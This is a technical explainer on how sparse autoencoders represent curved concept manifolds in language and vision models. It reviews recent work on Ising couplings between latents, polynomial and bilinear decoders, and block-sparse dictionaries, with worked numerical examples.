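Researchers call a smooth curved set of points, such as a circle, a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for ages, temperatures, colours and other quantities in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly.

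An SAE can represent a manifold with single directions, but it may need many of them. Suppose an SAE has N directions evenly spaced around a circle and can activate only one latent for each point. A point halfway between two directions then has a reconstruction error of sin(π/N) times the radius. Keeping that error below 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, although two coordinates describe the circle exactly.

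The problem gets much worse with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if a feature fills part of a d-dimensional space and only k < d latents can be active for it, the number of directions needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

With d = 6, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this lower bound by 100,000 if k = 1, but by only 10 if k = 3.

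Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough.

They trained five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. As they used more latents to describe a manifold, the share explained kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the same final digit in every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

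Steering with a single latent sometimes works poorly. This could be because the latent is one of many that divide up a curved manifold, so moving the activation in a straight line along that latent's direction takes it off the manifold.

### An Ising model of active latents

To find which latents belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. In a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align or oppose each other. For an SAE, let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

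P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between two latents, with the others held fixed. The odds that latent i is active are e^(4J) times as high when latent j is active as when it is not. For J = 0.5, this factor is 7.4. For J = −0.5, it is 0.14.

Couplings can distinguish direct links between latents from indirect ones. If two latents tend to be active together only because each is often active with a third, they are correlated, but their coupling can be zero.

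The signs of the couplings help distinguish the three cases. In capture, the latents are active together and most couplings are positive. In shattering, latents for different stretches exclude each other, so the couplings are negative. In dilution, the signs are mixed.

On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, the couplings grouped latents correctly. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues tested nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used in their search, did not separate them clearly. Nine latents make a small test, but the failure of cosine similarity makes sense, because latents that cover distant parts of a circle need not point in similar directions.

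When applied to a whole SAE, the method found the known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a new one related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still think that grouping latents after training is an unreliable workaround, because some latents respond to several unrelated things and make the groups less distinct.

### Coupled activity and joint effects

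The couplings show which latents tend to be active together in natural text, not whether their effects on behaviour add up. A coupling between two latents is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for them to interact.

| Pair of latents | Coupling J | Interaction in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Active independently, but a later neuron needs both | Zero | Large |
| Usually active together, with a linear effect on the output | Positive | Zero |
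| Monday and Tuesday latents that are never active together | Strongly negative | Unknown until someone activates both |

In a magnet at equilibrium, the same J describes both the statistics and the energy, because the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). No comparable law connects how often features occur together in text with their effect on a network's output, so the Ising couplings are not a counterpart of Landau's pair interaction f, despite the similar formulas. Ma and colleagues switched features on and off at random when they measured SAR, so the natural couplings between those features could not affect the result.

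### Multiplying features in the decoder

Some researchers have built combinations of features into the SAE itself. *PolySAE* keeps the usual encoder but adds products of feature strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖtᵢⱼₖ

Each pair of features has its own vector pᵢⱼ, each triple has its own vector tᵢⱼₖ, and training sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃. An ordinary SAE with only a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent could not distinguish "Starbucks" from a passage that involves both a star and coffee. A pair term lets the decoder add a separate direction for the combination.

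With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to store a separate vector for each. The polynomial SAE instead calculates a small number of weighted sums, squares each one, and multiplies it by an output direction cᵣ. The vector for a pair is then

pᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ

where uᵢᵣ is the weight of feature i in sum r. The triple terms use cubes in the same way. For GPT-2 Small, 64 sums were enough for each, adding about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

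Suppose "star" has a weight of 0.5 in one of the sums and "coffee" has 0.4, and both have strength 1. The square of the sum is 0.9² = 0.81. Of this, 0.40 comes from the pair, 0.25 from "star" alone and 0.16 from "coffee" alone. The added terms can therefore also improve the fit by making a single feature's contribution nonlinear.

The method was tested on four language models with three types of SAE each. For each classification task, a simple classifier used the one latent that best separated the classes. The average F1 score rose by about 8 percentage points. Gains were 11 to 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

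The polynomial decoder's advantage shrinks when the classifier can use more latents. With TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, its lead, calculated from the reported scores, falls from 10.8 points with one latent to 2.4 with five. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead with five latents. The polynomial decoder may therefore concentrate information about a class in one latent without making the features as a whole more informative.

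### Whether the network itself multiplies features

*PolySAE* acknowledges that an ordinary SAE can avoid the problem by having a dedicated "Starbucks" latent. One decoder could then produce a vector as a product while another represents it as a single direction, and good reconstruction cannot show which description matches the network's computation. If the network's activations contained many products that a sum of directions could not represent, the extra terms should reduce the error. The squared error was lower in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, although the differences were generally small.

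The learned pair terms do not simply copy which features occur together. In GPT-2 Small, their size had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together. The correlation was 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features, but that is expected because covariance depends directly on joint activity. Random pair weights could also have a correlation near zero, so the result does not show that the products are meaningful.

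Some more direct evidence suggests that the pairs are meaningful. A language model scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well each matched the concept suggested by its two features, and 12% scored above 0.9. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs would make this figure easier to interpret.

The steering experiments do not test multiplication either, because they added only dᵢ + dⱼ and left out the pair term. In one of them, adding the "canada" and "oil" directions to GPT-2 led it to mention the Keystone XL pipeline. Across 324 prompts, steering of this kind made the intended word more likely relative to other words in 71% of cases. These results show that the decoder directions are useful and that adding two of them can be enough to suggest a combined concept.

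A researcher could test whether the network multiplies features by varying "star" and "coffee" separately at an earlier layer. If the network does multiply them, the component along the pair's direction at the later layer should appear only when both are present and grow with the product of their strengths.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE together with a second component for combinations of features. This reduced the reconstruction error on OpenLLaMA-3B by 41.3%. But part of the second component was linear, which gives the features another way to add up. The linear part alone reduced a measure of error in the model's predictions by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Most of the improvement therefore does not require multiplying features together.

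Claflin also changed one combined feature and measured its effect on words sorted by formality and emotion, such as "perhaps" and "devastated". The effects of these two properties were not additive (p = 0.027). The experiment varied two properties of the output words but only one feature, so it does not measure an interaction between two features.

### Blocks of directions

Another option is to keep the sum but divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions, as *Structuring Sparsity* does (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the coordinates inside an active block can take any values, so one block can represent a whole circle.

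The blocks were judged by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to describe which units are active, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Listing which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, listing the 30 active directions individually, out of 3,000, takes about 239 bits.

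In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, a single block covered curves at all the different angles. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons for these angles, and SAEs had found even more latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi applied a similar method to language models. They trained 4,096 groups of six directions on GPT-2, with 20 groups active at a time. The table compares the groups' scores with the best score among three ordinary types of SAE.

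| Measure | Groups of six | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Identifying a family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-modelling performance recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups kept related information together, but they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and were harder to describe. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, a range that a short label can easily miss.

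Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on whole groups of features in Mistral 7B. Removing everything in the subspace of the month group reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. On other prompts, adding a vector from that group raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors had little effect. The group affects whether the model predicts a month, but the model could still often produce one without it.

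Using blocks does not guarantee that each feature gets a single block of its own. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used synthetic data with 128 known features. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36% for a single SAE latent and 65% for SAE latents grouped after training. But even with as many blocks as features, some features split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, and which features split changed from run to run. Other blocks combined up to three unrelated features.

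A selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) instead used labelled objects in images to guide the blocks. This made the blocks more coherent, even compared with blocks trained on the same labels without the guided starting directions. Because the method needs labels, it is less suited to discovering features that nobody has thought of.

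### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder uses latents that measure squared distances along directions. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build latents from sums such as

z = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)²

If the weekday circle is centred on zero and v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions in its plane, z has the same value for every weekday. One latent can then detect that a weekday is present, and the two projections show which day it is. An ordinary latent with a single direction in this plane would respond strongly to some days and not at all to others.

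In a small Qwen 3.5 model, latents that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than latents with only one. But individual latents were still not reproducible. Between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, they agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Squaring also loses the sign, so x and −x give the same value. Dooms and colleagues left ablation of these latents to future work, so it is not yet known how well they match what the network uses.

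### Evidence for a successful change of units

Physicists often remove an interaction by choosing new units. Suppose two weights on springs have positions x₁ and x₂, and a third spring joins them. In suitable units, their potential energy is

E = ½x₁² + ½x₂² + ½c(x₁ − x₂)²

The last term makes the motion of each weight depend on the other. Now let s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The same energy is

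E = ½s² + ½(1 + 2c)d²

This has no term that mixes s and d, however stiff the connecting spring is. If the weights have equal masses, each of the new units oscillates at its own frequency, which an experimenter can measure. Similarly, waves of charge and spin describe a Luttinger liquid more simply than the original electrons do.

For a network, the corresponding evidence would be that the new units have simpler effects on behaviour. Better reconstruction or clearer labels would not be enough. This test also needs a control, because grouping makes it too easy to pass when interactions within a group are no longer counted. Putting every feature in a single group would eliminate all interactions between groups without explaining anything.

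A fair test could extend the SAR experiments by sorting 16 latents into four groups of four and fitting a formula that adds up the groups' effects but allows any response within each group. This formula has 61 coefficients, more than the additive formula over single latents but fewer than the pairwise one. It covers 24 of the 120 possible pairs, so random groups would account for about a fifth of the variation due to pair interactions on average. Groups that match the network's own units should account for much more, including on new prompts. Each group also needs a simple internal description, such as an angle, and should reappear when a researcher retrains the dictionary.

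Even the right units may interact, because their interaction can be the computation itself. In the weekday task, suppose a score is 1 when the answer is Wednesday and 0 otherwise. For each of the seven starting days, exactly one of the seven durations gives Wednesday. The average score is therefore 1/7 for every starting day, and it is also 1/7 for every duration. As a result, a formula that adds an effect of the day to an effect of the duration explains none of the variation in the score. The rule is still simple if the day is represented as an angle, because the duration is then the amount to rotate it.
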